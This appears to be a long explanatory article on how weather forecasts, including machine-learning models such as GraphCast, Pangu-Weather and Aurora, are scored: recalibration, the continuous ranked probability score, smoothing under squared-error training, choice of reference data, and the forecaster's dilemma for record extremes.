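If events that a forecaster gives a 100% chance have consistently happened half the time, users can read that forecaster's 100% as 50%. Meteorologists make this kind of adjustment systematically and call it post-processing. They compare a model's past forecasts with what happened, work out a correction, and apply it to new forecasts.

If Finley had replaced each "yes" in his tornado forecasts with 28% and each "no" with 0.9%, the frequencies that Köppen worked out, his Brier score would have been about 14% better than that of a constant forecast at the average frequency. His forecasts already had the resolution needed for that improvement, but the yes-or-no wording didn't show it.

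That 14% is too optimistic, because the corrections were fitted to the same 2,803 forecasts they are supposed to improve. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that, for this reason, the usual decomposition overstates how much recalibration could improve the forecasts. A fair test would fit the correction on one period and score it on another.

Recalibration can't add knowledge. Zhu and Ebert, in teaching material on probability forecasts, say that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability (their word for calibration) but can't improve resolution. Recalibrating A changes nothing, and recalibrating C gives B. Relabelling C's forecasts can't improve on B, because they don't distinguish the 25 wet days from the 25 dry days that got the same number.

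Hamill trained a network instead of just correcting the naive method, partly because correction would have removed most of the really high probabilities. The naive method's 90% forecasts came true about 77% of the time, so a correction would have lowered them to 77%. The network also used information that the naive method ignored, such as whether the forecast rain formed one solid area or scattered cells. I would still expect simple recalibration to have closed much of the gap between the methods, because Hamill found that they ranked wet and dry cases almost equally well and that the network's advantage lay mainly in calibration. He didn't test a recalibrated version of the naive method, so his results don't settle how much the extra information helped.

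The US National Weather Service (2026) produces its National Blend of Models by correcting each input model using its recent errors and then combining the models, mostly giving more weight to those that have lately done better. For the chance of rain, experts set the weights. NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026) reports that the May upgrade greatly expanded the Blend's probability forecasts. Kurki, Cabrera and Karanko (2025) point out in *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting* that neural weather models can also give poorly calibrated rain probabilities, and they borrow correction methods from computer vision, where image-recognition programs have the same fault.

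### From yes-or-no events to quantities

Most forecasts are about amounts, such as degrees or millimetres, and an ensemble gives a whole spread of possible values. The standard score for these is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, in *Verification*, a textbook chapter, give its formula as:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the observed value, X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast, and E means the average. The first term is the average distance between the forecast's values and the observation. The second is half the average distance between two of the forecast's values, and it offsets the part of the first term that comes from stating an honest range. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same units as the forecast.

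Suppose the temperature turns out to be 17 degrees and three ensembles of three members each have an average of 18:

- 18, 18 and 18 scores 1.00
- 16, 18 and 20 scores 0.78
- 10, 18 and 26 scores 2.11

For a forecast with no spread, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it can be used to compare a single forecast with an ensemble. A moderate spread improves the score here, and a huge one makes it much worse. The CRPS is also the Brier score for the probability of exceeding a threshold, integrated over every possible threshold. Like the Brier score, it is proper.

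The CRPS needs an adjustment for small ensembles, because its second term usually includes each member's distance from itself, which is zero. The "fair" CRPS leaves out those zeros. Developers also train models to minimise the fair CRPS, so that training doesn't push a model to state more or less certainty than the data support.

The **spread-skill ratio** tests calibration alone. It divides the typical spread of the ensemble members around their average by the typical error of that average. In a calibrated ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member, so it should lie about as far from the average as the members do, and the ratio should be close to 1. A ratio of 0.8 means the ensemble is overconfident.

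A **rank histogram** shows how often the observed temperature falls in each position among the 50 ensemble members, sorted from coldest to warmest. There are 51 possible positions, and if the ensemble is calibrated, the observations fall in each equally often over many forecasts. If the observations pile up at both ends, the ensemble is too narrow, and if they pile up in the middle, it is too wide. A slope from one side to the other means the forecasts are systematically too warm or too cold.

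A histogram can look flat because there are too few cases. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated forecasters with known faults, and with 1,000 forecasts the histograms revealed only the worst of them. In one simulation the CRPS ranked the true distribution third, behind two imperfect ones, but with a million forecasts the ranking was correct. They recommend using several scores and always giving margins of error, which is sound advice for anyone testing an AI assistant on a few hundred predictions.

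### As sharp as possible, but calibrated

An ensemble can pass the calibration checks and still be a poor forecast. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, built an ensemble from a machine-learning model that forecasts directly from raw observations. Its spread-skill ratio was 1.03 one day ahead and 0.93 ten days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble started at 1.24, which is too wide, and settled just above 1. The machine-learning ensemble was better calibrated one day ahead, but its errors were larger. Its CRPS was 71% worse than ECMWF's at that range and still 9–17% worse by day ten.

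Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen quote a principle from the statisticians Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. A sharp forecast gives probabilities close to 0% or 100%, or a narrow range of temperatures. Forecasts based on climatology are calibrated but rarely sharp.

Forecasters can make their probabilities sharper, meaning more varied, without having more information, so calibration has to come first. In the warm season, The Weather Channel's probabilities of rain varied more for eight and nine days ahead than for the next day. Those long-range forecasts did worse than forecasting the average frequency of rain. Bickel and colleagues calculated that recalibrating them would have given them positive skill but made them less sharp.

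## What can a good average score hide?

Unlike an ensemble, a model that issues a single forecast has to give one number even when many outcomes are possible. Most developers of the first machine-learning weather models trained them to minimize mean squared error against ERA5. The forecast that minimizes this error is the average of all the outcomes that could follow from today's weather.

Suppose a storm two days ahead is equally likely to hit a town, bringing winds of 100 km/h, or to miss it, leaving 20 km/h. A forecast of 100 is exactly right half the time and 80 off the other half, so its mean squared error is 3,200. A forecast of 20 has the same error. A forecast of 60 is always 40 off and has a mean squared error of 1,600, so the forecast with the best score is a wind speed that won't occur. Similarly, if a chemical reaction were equally likely to yield 80% or nothing, a model scored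 on squared error would do best by predicting 40%.

### Why the maps turn smooth

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, worked out how far a forecast should shrink its swings to get the best score. Measure some quantity as a departure from normal, in units that give the real weather a standard deviation of 1. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r with the weather, then:

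expected squared error = s² + 1 − 2sr

If r is 0.5, a forecast with realistic swings (s = 1) has an expected error of 1.00, the same as always forecasting the average (s = 0). A forecast with swings half as large as the real ones (s = 0.5) has an error of 0.75. The error is always lowest when s = r. This is why the best mix of persistence and climatology kept only half of today's departure from normal.

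Small features such as fronts and storm cores become unpredictable sooner than continent-sized highs and lows. Training on squared error therefore weakens the small features first, and weakens them more as the lead time grows. Subich and colleagues tracked this during GraphCast's training. For temperature patterns about 400 km across, the size of the variations the model predicted first shrank to match their low correlation with the actual weather, then recovered only partly as the correlation improved. In five-day forecasts, the finished model had lost a quarter of the natural variation at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, although its grid points are only about 28 km apart.

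According to Subich and colleagues, GraphCast's developers repeated their tests with optimally blurred forecasts to show that smoothing didn't account for all of the model's advantage.

### A storm in the wrong place

In a simple example, a storm drops 20 mm of rain on each of the fourth and fifth cells in a row of ten, and none elsewhere. Each cell is 25 km wide. One model forecasts the same storm 50 km too far east, on the sixth and seventh cells. Another forecasts the same total rainfall but spreads it out, with 5 mm on each cell from the second to the ninth. A third forecasts no rain at all. The scores below are in millimetres, and lower is better.

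| Forecast | Root mean square error | Mean absolute error | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right storm, 50 km off | 12.6 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Thin rain over eight cells | 7.7 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| No rain | 8.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Like the isolated thunderstorms in WMO's example, the misplaced storm counts as both a miss and a false alarm, so it is wrong in four cells, while the dry forecast is wrong in only two. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The thin rain has the lowest root mean square error because squaring penalises a few large errors more than many small ones. Absolute error favours the median outcome instead of the average, and here it ranks the dry forecast first. The misplaced storm, the most useful of the three to a human forecaster, comes last on both measures.

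The last column shows neighbourhood scoring, which gives credit for the right weather nearby. For each cell, the verifier treats the forecast values in that cell and the two on either side as a five-member ensemble. In the fifth cell, the misplaced storm gives 0, 0, 0, 20 and 20 mm, or a 40% chance of 20 mm. The verifier scores each ensemble with the CRPS and averages the scores over the row, counting cells beyond the ends of the row as dry. The realistic storm now ranks first and the thin rain last.

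Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, used this method to compare GraphCast with the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a physics-based weather model covering the United States on a 3-kilometre grid. They scored 973 forecasts from each model, issued over 32 months from January 2022, by comparing six-hour rain totals up to 48 hours ahead with rain gauge measurements. They also used a version of the CRPS that counts only rain above a local threshold, which about 1% of six-hour totals exceed.

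| Forecast values used for each gauge | All rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest grid point of each model | HRRR better for the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better at all lead times |
| All grid points in areas of similar size | HRRR better at all lead times | HRRR better at short lead times only |

The choice of neighbourhood size reverses the ranking for heavy rain in the first hours. HRRR gains most from a wider neighbourhood because it forecasts small, intense storms and so incurs the double penalty more often. GraphCast rarely forecasts heavy rain at all. Its coarse grid explains only part of this, because averaging HRRR's rain over an area the size of a GraphCast cell reduced the heavy amounts by far less than GraphCast's shortfall.

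The comparison is uneven because an area of 21 by 27 km contains 63 HRRR values but only one GraphCast value, so only the HRRR forecast can represent uncertainty there. Loveday and Hertneky kept such differences because they wanted to test the forecasts as meteorologists receive them. When they widened the area to 63 by 81 km, which gives GraphCast nine values, HRRR still did better for heavy rain only at short lead times. They suggest that this early advantage may come from the rain-radar data in HRRR's starting state.

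The right neighbourhood size depends on who uses the forecast. A forecaster using a map to judge whether a region will get storms can accept a 50-kilometre error, but someone checking a phone app for the value in one town can't. Loveday and Hertneky consider point-by-point scoring suitable for these app users. With a large neighbourhood, a forecast can also score well despite a serious mistake, such as putting a flood in the wrong valley.

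### When developers train on the score

Verifiers used to calculate scores after a forecast was finished. WMO reported that the main point of an October 2025 workshop of more than 200 specialists was that developers now use the same scores to train machine learning models, so the choice of score shapes how a model behaves. Some scores lead to forecasts that are too smooth, and others to forecasts with too much rain.

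Subich and colleagues showed how much depends on the score by changing it and retraining GraphCast. The squared error above can be rewritten as:

(s − 1)² + 2s(1 − r)

The first part penalises swings of the wrong size, and the second penalises poor correlation. Because the second part is multiplied by s, a model can reduce it by shrinking its swings without improving the correlation. The researchers replaced that s with the larger of s² and 1, so a model can no longer reduce the second part by making its swings too small. With r at 0.5, the total penalty is now 1.00 for realistic swings and 1.25 for halved swings. They applied this separately at each scale, from the whole globe down to the finest detail.

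Retraining the model took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about a year to train a model of similar size from scratch. The retrained GraphCast kept realistic detail down to about 160 km. Five days before Hurricane Ian in September 2022, both versions placed the storm within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it far too weak. For that summer's tropical cyclones, the two versions had similar position errors, but the retrained one predicted wind speeds much better. Subich and colleagues also made rough ensembles by combining nine forecasts that started 12 hours apart. The retrained version had a better CRPS, but the error of the ensemble average hardly changed.

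It also had a new fault, producing more fine detail in long forecasts than the real atmosphere has. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports a similar contrast between models. Most of those trained on squared error lost energy as the forecast went on, while FourCastNet 3, trained on the CRPS, gained it. A proper score removes a forecaster's reason to misstate probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that each forecast map looks realistic.

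Low error on the score used in training is therefore weak evidence that a model is good in other respects. Verifiers need some measures that the developers did not train on. Bröcker and colleagues also ask for agreed methods to treat or exclude the effect of smoothing. The problem also arose in biology, in the Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest to predict how cells respond to genetic changes, where entrants exploited the scores.

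### Looking for physics in the forecasts

*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) was among the first studies to examine what good average scores can hide. Bonavita, a scientist at ECMWF, compared Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, and found that Pangu-Weather lost detail below about 500 to 700 km, despite its 28 km grid. More than five days ahead, Pangu-Weather forecast Typhoon Doksuri of July 2023 as a shallow low with a central pressure of 986 hectopascals (hPa), while the IFS forecast 957 hPa. The real storm reached 944 hPa, and lower pressure means a stronger storm.

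He also checked whether the wind matched the pressure. Well above the ground and away from the equator, the force pushing air from high to low pressure nearly balances the turning effect of the Earth's rotation, so the pressure pattern largely determines the wind. This is called geostrophic balance. The small part of the wind that departs from it makes air converge and rise, which produces rain. In Pangu-Weather's forecasts, this part was too weak and weakened further with lead time. Upward and downward motion was about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts on a similar grid. These figures come from a few days in September 2023, so the size of the fault is less certain than its existence.

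Bonavita suspected that smooth forecasts explained part of Pangu-Weather's good scores, but he showed that the model was not simply imitating an ensemble average. Its forecasts had less fine detail than ECMWF's ensemble average on the first day and more large-scale variation by the fifth.

Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, extended such checks to several models and a full year, using one ten-day forecast for each day of 2020. On the tenth day they found:

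| | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finest realistic detail (km) | 112 | 505 | 1,127 | 315 | 3,128 |
| Drift in the air's total water, compared with ERA5 (% a day) | −0.10 | −0.27 | +0.18 | +0.02 | no data |
| Extra mismatch between wind and pressure, compared with ERA5 (m/s) | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 28.8 |

The first row gives the scale below which a model has lost half of the wind energy found in ERA5. HRES and NeuralGCM stayed at the finest scale their grids allow. NeuralGCM, from Google, is a hybrid that calculates the large-scale flow from equations and leaves the rest to a neural network. Training it takes about six times the resources needed for GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. By the tenth day, the winds in FuXi, from Fudan University in Shanghai, no longer fitted its pressure field. HRES, which is physics-based, also lost water, and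 its total energy drifted more than GraphCast's.

Later models can err in the opposite direction. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model to capture physical balances* (2026) reports that the forecast winds for storm Poly departed too much from balance, and that smoothing the fields reduced the imbalance.

*ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six machine-learning models and the US Global Forecast System on 820 heatwaves, cold spells, rainstorms and tropical cyclones. It calculated 25 physical quantities, such as how much moisture the wind carries into a region, from each forecast and from ERA5, and turned the differences into a score out of 100. For one cyclone, Meari, two forecasts had errors within 10% of each other on each of 15 standard fields, but their physics scores were 9.5 points apart. No model was best at everything.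 Microsoft's Aurora had the most realistic winds around the centre of cyclones, and GraphCast the most realistic warm core. The scores depend on tolerances that Wang and colleagues chose, so the individual quantities are more useful to a developer than the total.

### Trying to prove a forecast impossible

In *What is a realistic forecast?* (2026), Zied Ben-Bouallègue of ECMWF proposes a place for such checks alongside ordinary verification. The paper follows Murphy's essay on forecast goodness and separates three meanings of realism. Functional realism, which verification measures, is how close forecasts are to what happened on each occasion. Structural realism means that forecasts have the same statistics as the weather, such as the same frequency of strong winds. Physical realism means that a forecast is consistent with what scientists know about the atmosphere.

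Ben-Bouallègue calls the test of physical realism falsification, a term from the philosopher Karl Popper. For Popper, scientists reject a theory when an observation contradicts it. Ben-Bouallègue reverses the roles, so that meteorologists reject a forecast when established theory rules it out. For example, machine-learning models sometimes forecast slightly negative rainfall, and Loveday and Hertneky had to set those values to zero. Negative rainfall is impossible, but a forecast of −0.1 mm on a dry day barely affects any average score.

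The three kinds of realism can conflict. For a single forecast, restoring natural variation improves structural realism but can raise the squared error, as when s goes from r to 1. One score also isn't enough to judge forecasts of a storm like Ciarán, which struck north-west Europe in November 2023. Machine-learning models predicted its track well, but they generally forecast its strongest winds as too weak and sometimes misrepresented how it intensified.

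Ben-Bouallègue also warns that models that generate detailed maps can hallucinate features that look statistically plausible but that someone who understands the weather would recognise as mistakes. These seldom show up in scores, so experts have to look through individual forecasts. He accepts that there is no agreed way to quantify physical realism, that physics-based forecasts contain artefacts too, and that obeying the laws of physics doesn't make a forecast accurate. Physical realism matters more for studying a changing climate than for forecasting tomorrow's temperature.

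In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (August 2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues trained a model on ERA5 in reverse, to work out yesterday's weather from today's. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing wipe out small differences in the air. Reversing them magnifies small errors until the calculation blows up, as happens when scientists run physical equations backwards. But the backward model stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward counterpart.

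The models also lacked the butterfly effect. In a physics-based model, the smaller a change to the starting state, the faster it grows at first. In the machine-learning models, small changes grew slowly whatever their size. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast motions. In a simplified mathematical system where they could include every scale, the models behaved much more like physics-based ones, but their forecasts became about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed the same pattern. The version that steps forward a day at a time was skilful for 9.3 days, while the hourly version had more butterfly-like growth but was skilful for only 2.0. Part of the lost skill may come from applying an imperfect model 24 times as often.

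So a model can fail a test of physics and still forecast well, perhaps partly for the same reason. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models learn how small motions affect large ones without reproducing the rapid growth of errors in the small motions. That may help them forecast next week's pressure pattern, but using them to study how far ahead weather is predictable would give the wrong answer.

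### Which record counts as the truth?

All these comparisons need a record of what happened, and the three main ones are weather station data, a centre's own analysis and ERA5. Loveday and Hertneky chose rain gauges because ERA5 is too dry over the United States. A model trained on ERA5 may copy that error, and scoring it against ERA5 would not reveal it. Gauges also have a drawback, because they measure rain at single points while a model forecasts an average over a whole grid cell.

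Kasteleyn and colleagues had this problem in their physics checks. Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM seemed to reproduce the change of temperature with height better than HRES when the researchers scored all three against ERA5, but HRES did better when they scored it against its own analysis.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, a study of record-breaking weather, measured how much the choice can matter. They compared four machine-learning ensembles with IFS-ENS over land in 2022. Scored against ERA5, all four had a better CRPS for temperature than IFS-ENS. The researchers then kept the forecasts and changed only the reference, to the analyses from which HRES starts. For forecasts 48 hours ahead, this gave:

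| Ensemble | Data behind its training and starting state | Temperature CRPS compared with IFS-ENS, against HRES analyses |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast-mini | ERA5 | 61% worse |
| ArchesWeatherGen | ERA5 | 58% worse |
| U-Cast | ERA5 | 43% worse |
| WeatherNext 2 | ERA5, then HRES analyses | 31% better |

This is probably because each model reproduces the systematic features of the data it learned from. ERA5 comes from an older version of the IFS, and the 2022 HRES analyses come from a much newer version on a finer grid, so the two differ systematically, especially in the tropics. For example, the highest temperatures of each month over tropical land are typically cooler in the HRES analyses. A model trained on ERA5 and started from it forecasts ERA5's version of the temperature, so it has an error against HRES analyses even when it predicts the weather correctly. IFS-ENS is at a disadvantage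 when scored against ERA5, because it comes from the same operational system as the HRES analyses. Google fine-tuned WeatherNext 2 on those analyses and started its forecasts from them. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that they didn't isolate this cause, since WeatherNext 2 also had more recent training data and the models differ in design.

Single forecasts showed the same reversal in 2020. These are the root mean square errors for land temperature 48 hours ahead, in degrees:

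| | Scored against ERA5 | Scored against HRES analyses |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| GraphCast | 0.98 | 1.36 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| FuXi | 1.02 | 1.41 |

HRES has the largest error in the first column and the smallest in the second. Its two errors differ by 0.64 degrees, so the two records of the weather must differ from each other by at least that much, as a root mean square. That is much larger than the gap between GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which is about a tenth of a degree.

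A reversal can't show which record is closer to the real weather, and even when the two records agree, they can share an error. Scoring every model against its own analysis, as ECMWF does when it compares centres, would remove the advantage one model gets when all are scored against its analysis, but it wouldn't catch shared errors. Van Velthoven and colleagues recommend comparing the same forecasts with several analyses and with independent station measurements.

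Laboratory data raise the same difficulty. If developers train and test a model on measurements from the same laboratory, part of its score comes from having learned that laboratory's instruments and procedures. They could find out how much by scoring the same predictions against a second laboratory's measurements of the same experiments.

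## How can forecasts of rare extremes be scored fairly?

Suppose extreme heat occurs on 10 days out of 1,000. One forecaster predicts it every day. Another predicts it on 12 days and is right on 7 of them.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct "no extreme" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts it every day | 10 | 0 | 990 | 0 |
| Predicts it on 12 days | 7 | 3 | 5 | 985 |

If a verifier looks only at the 10 extreme days, the first forecaster has a perfect record and the other has missed three. All 990 false alarms fell on days the verifier left out. Percentage correct misled Finley's readers in the opposite direction, by making a forecaster who never warns look best over all his occasions. Scoring only the tornado days would favor a forecaster who always warns.

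People select cases in this way whenever they ask, after a disaster, who saw it coming. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects examples from the news. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the media credited economists who had predicted it with superior foresight. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter because they had not warned the public before an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila. The supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later. Lerch and colleagues call the resulting problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people check forecasts only after catastrophes, the best strategy is to predict a catastrophe every time, and a forecaster who gives honest probabilities looks incompetent.

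Judging an AI scientific assistant by its best-known successes is selective in the same way. An assistant that called every compound promising would get credit for predicting every successful drug, even though it couldn't distinguish them from the failures.

### Why selecting by outcome rewards exaggeration

The algebra behind the Brier score shows what goes wrong. If a forecaster believes that the chance of an extreme is q and announces p, the expected penalty over all days is:

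q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected penalty is smallest when the forecaster announces a probability p equal to q, the probability of the extreme event. If a verifier scores only the days when the event occurred, the penalty for forecasts on other days disappears, and the forecaster does best by announcing 100%, whatever q is.

Giving extreme days extra weight, instead of dropping the others, causes a milder version of the same fault. If each extreme day counts w times, a forecaster who believes the chance of an extreme is q does best by announcing wq / (wq + 1 − q). With w = 10, a forecaster who believes the chance is 1% would do best to announce 9%. Lerch and colleagues show more generally that a proper score stops being proper when verifiers multiply it by a weight that varies with the outcome. Forecasters then gain by multiplying their honest probabilities by the same weight and rescaling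 them to add up to 100%.

Forecasts of a single number have the same problem. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, and the unpredictable part made up two-thirds of the variance. The perfect forecaster announced the predictable part, while the "extremist" added 2.5 to it every time.

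| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error is ten times the perfect forecaster's over all outcomes, but a quarter lower on the largest ones. This reversal happens only when outcomes are hard to predict. When the unpredictable part of the outcome is small enough, the perfect forecaster has the lower error on the extremes too. Scoring only the extremes should therefore distort comparisons more for weather forecasts a week ahead than for tomorrow's.

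Verifiers can safely select cases by the forecast, such as all the days on which someone forecast extreme heat, because honest forecasts should match outcomes on average in any group chosen that way. A reliability diagram groups cases in much the same way.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Before the outcome is known, a verifier can choose a score that emphasizes extremes. The CRPS adds up Brier scores for every possible threshold. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, adds up only those for thresholds above a chosen level, such as 35 degrees. Each Brier score is proper, so the sum is too. Every day stays in the sample, and the score still penalizes a forecaster on a mild day for any probability placed above 35 degrees.

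To calculate the threshold-weighted CRPS, the verifier replaces every value below 35 degrees with 35, in both the forecast and the observation, and then calculates the ordinary CRPS. Suppose the 10 hot days in the opening example all reach 39 degrees and the others stay below 35. A careful forecaster issues a three-member ensemble of 34, 37 and 40 degrees on the hot days and on 10 other days, and keeps every member below 35 on the remaining 980.

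| Forecaster | Ordinary CRPS, hot days only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all days |
|---|---|---|
| Always 40 degrees | 1.00 | 4.96 |
| Careful ensemble | 1.33 | 0.024 |
| Always 30 degrees | 9.00 | 0.040 |

A forecast that always predicts heat scores best when only the hot days are counted. Over all days, it scores about two hundred times worse than the careful ensemble, which has a skill of 0.39 relative to a forecast that never predicts heat.

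The threshold has to come from earlier data, such as the highest temperature on record before the test began. If verifiers chose it after seeing the test period, the outcomes would again influence which forecasts look good.

Threshold weighting discards information. Two forecasts that differ only below the threshold get the same score, so verifiers still need the ordinary CRPS alongside it. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the threshold-weighted CRPS gave the extremist a much worse score (0.575) but barely separated the perfect forecaster (0.018) from one who knew only the long-run distribution (0.019). The ordinary CRPS separated those two more clearly, at 0.46 and 0.57. Lerch and colleagues also measured how often a statistical test would pick the correct one of two distributions. For thresholds far out in the tail, a test using the ordinary logarithmic score picked it much more often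 than tests using weighted scores.

### Record heat, cold and wind

The forecaster's dilemma became central to a dispute about machine-learning weather models in 2026. In April, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) published *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, the first global test of how well these models forecast weather more extreme than any in the local record.

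A value in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record if it went beyond the highest temperature, lowest temperature or strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same land grid cell and calendar month. Antarctica was excluded. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each grid cell and time is counted separately, so one large heatwave contributes many records.

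Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and Pangu-Weather had smaller wind errors. When Zhang and colleagues scored only record-breaking events, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar. The machine-learning models forecast too few records, and their forecasts for record heat were too cool, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the temperature beat the old record. Zhang and colleagues thought this suggested that the models have an implicit cap near the most extreme value in their training data, which a model based on physical equations doesn't have.

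Erich Fischer, a co-author of the study, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly, as Tandon (2026) reported in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. Leonardo Olivetti, who wasn't involved in the study, told her that the three machine-learning models belonged to an older generation. Olivetti and Gabriele Messori had found in 2024 that such models did slightly better than physics-based ones on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events.

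Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and warned against judging models only by their errors on record days. They added two checks that don't depend on those errors in the same way. In one, they counted hits, misses and false alarms while shifting each model's forecasts up and down by as much as 1.5 standard deviations. At any given share of records caught, HRES produced fewer false alarms than the machine-learning models. In the other, they selected cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast forecast a record. HRES again had lower errors, though this set of cases was much smaller. In the main comparison, they scored HRES against ECMWF's analyses and the other models against ERA5, so the records weren't the same for all the models.

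Van Velthoven and colleagues objected that the growing shortfall is weaker evidence for a cap than it seems. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the predictable part of the outcome makes up a third of the variance, so the perfect forecast averages 0.67 when the outcome is 2 and 1 when the outcome is 3. Even the perfect forecaster's shortfall grows in proportion to the extreme, although nothing caps the forecasts.

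Smoothing alone doesn't explain why HRES did better, though. Suppose one model forecasts the exact average of all possible outcomes and another adds realistic random swings to that average. The swings are unrelated to those of the real atmosphere, so they are wrong in direction as often as right and increase the squared error even on record days. In the simulation, they would raise the error on the largest 5% of outcomes from 2.12 to 2.79. So if HRES beat the machine-learning models on record days, its forecasts contained more information, or they leaned towards extremes, or the machine-learning models didn't forecast the exact average.

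### How much do the forecasts reveal?

Forecasters can correct for a model's known errors. If a model has often forecast 38 degrees on days that reached 41, a forecaster who knows this will treat its next forecast of 38 as a warning that the temperature may go higher. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) measured how useful each model could be to a forecaster who makes such corrections.

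For each place, variable and lead time, they took a model's 702 forecasts from 2020 and estimated the range of outcomes that followed each forecast value, assuming only that a higher forecast never implies lower outcomes. This turned every single-valued forecast into a probability forecast, which they scored with the threshold-weighted CRPS. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time, including rainfall. For values above the local 99th percentile, FuXi was best at 28% of grid points, GraphCast at 26% and HRES at 19%, averaged over variables and lead times.

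The method measures potential performance, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to the same forecasts they scored. They also tried a version a weather service could use, fitting the correction for Pangu-Weather and HRES on forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applying it to 2020. The ranking mostly held, but the gap between potential and actual performance generally widened as the thresholds became more extreme. There are very few past examples of record heat to fit a correction to. Averaging all forecasts onto a 1.5-degree grid may also have removed useful detail, and more of it from some models than from others.

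### The same records under different scores

In October, Zhang joined Biegert and two others to try to explain why the earlier results disagreed. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with the operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora in 2022. All four models started from the same ECMWF analyses, and the researchers scored them against those analyses, using Zhang's definition of a record and changing only the score.

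| Score | Cases included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on record days | Records only | HRES generally best for heat, cold and wind |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | All | Aurora generally best, HRES worst at longer lead times |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS after recalibration | All | No consistent winner; Pangu-Weather generally worst |

To see where these reversals came from, they counted hits, misses and false alarms. The miss rate is the share of observed records that a model didn't forecast, and the false alarm ratio is the share of forecast records that didn't happen. The frequency bias is the number of records forecast divided by the number observed, so 1 is ideal. The table gives these figures for heat, pooled over lead times of one to ten days. The last two columns convert them to counts per 1,000 records observed.

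| | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 816 | 182 |

HRES caught about twice as many heat records as Aurora but raised nearly nine times as many false alarms. Squared error on record days ignores false alarms, so it reflects only HRES's advantage. HRES forecast 52% more heat records than occurred, which partly explains why it did better on those days. Its forecasts leaned towards heat, though less than the extremist's. Its frequency bias was 0.95 for cold and 0.99 for wind, so leaning towards extremes can't explain its advantage there. All the models struggled with wind, where HRES missed 62% of records and Aurora missed 90%.

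The threshold-weighted squared error counts false alarms but penalises them more heavily than misses. If the old record is 40 degrees, a forecast of 38 on a day that reaches 42 receives a penalty of 4 points, while a forecast of 42 on a day that reaches 38 receives 12. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's total penalty for heat, whereas misses made up 58% of Aurora's. Biegert and colleagues think the imbalance arises because the score is designed to reward forecasts of the average outcome. They warn against treating it as a measure of real-world losses, and they accept that the score favours models trained on squared error.

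They then split this score into calibration and information, much as Murphy split the Brier score. The four models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about records, with Pangu-Weather's containing the least. The models differed mostly in calibration, and HRES's calibration error grew sharply with lead time. Similarly, forecasters B and C in the hundred-day example could tell wet days from dry ones equally well but stated different probabilities. However, calibration here means a forecast should equal the average outcome that follows it. HRES produces one possible course of the weather, so meteorologists don't necessarily want it to meet that standard.

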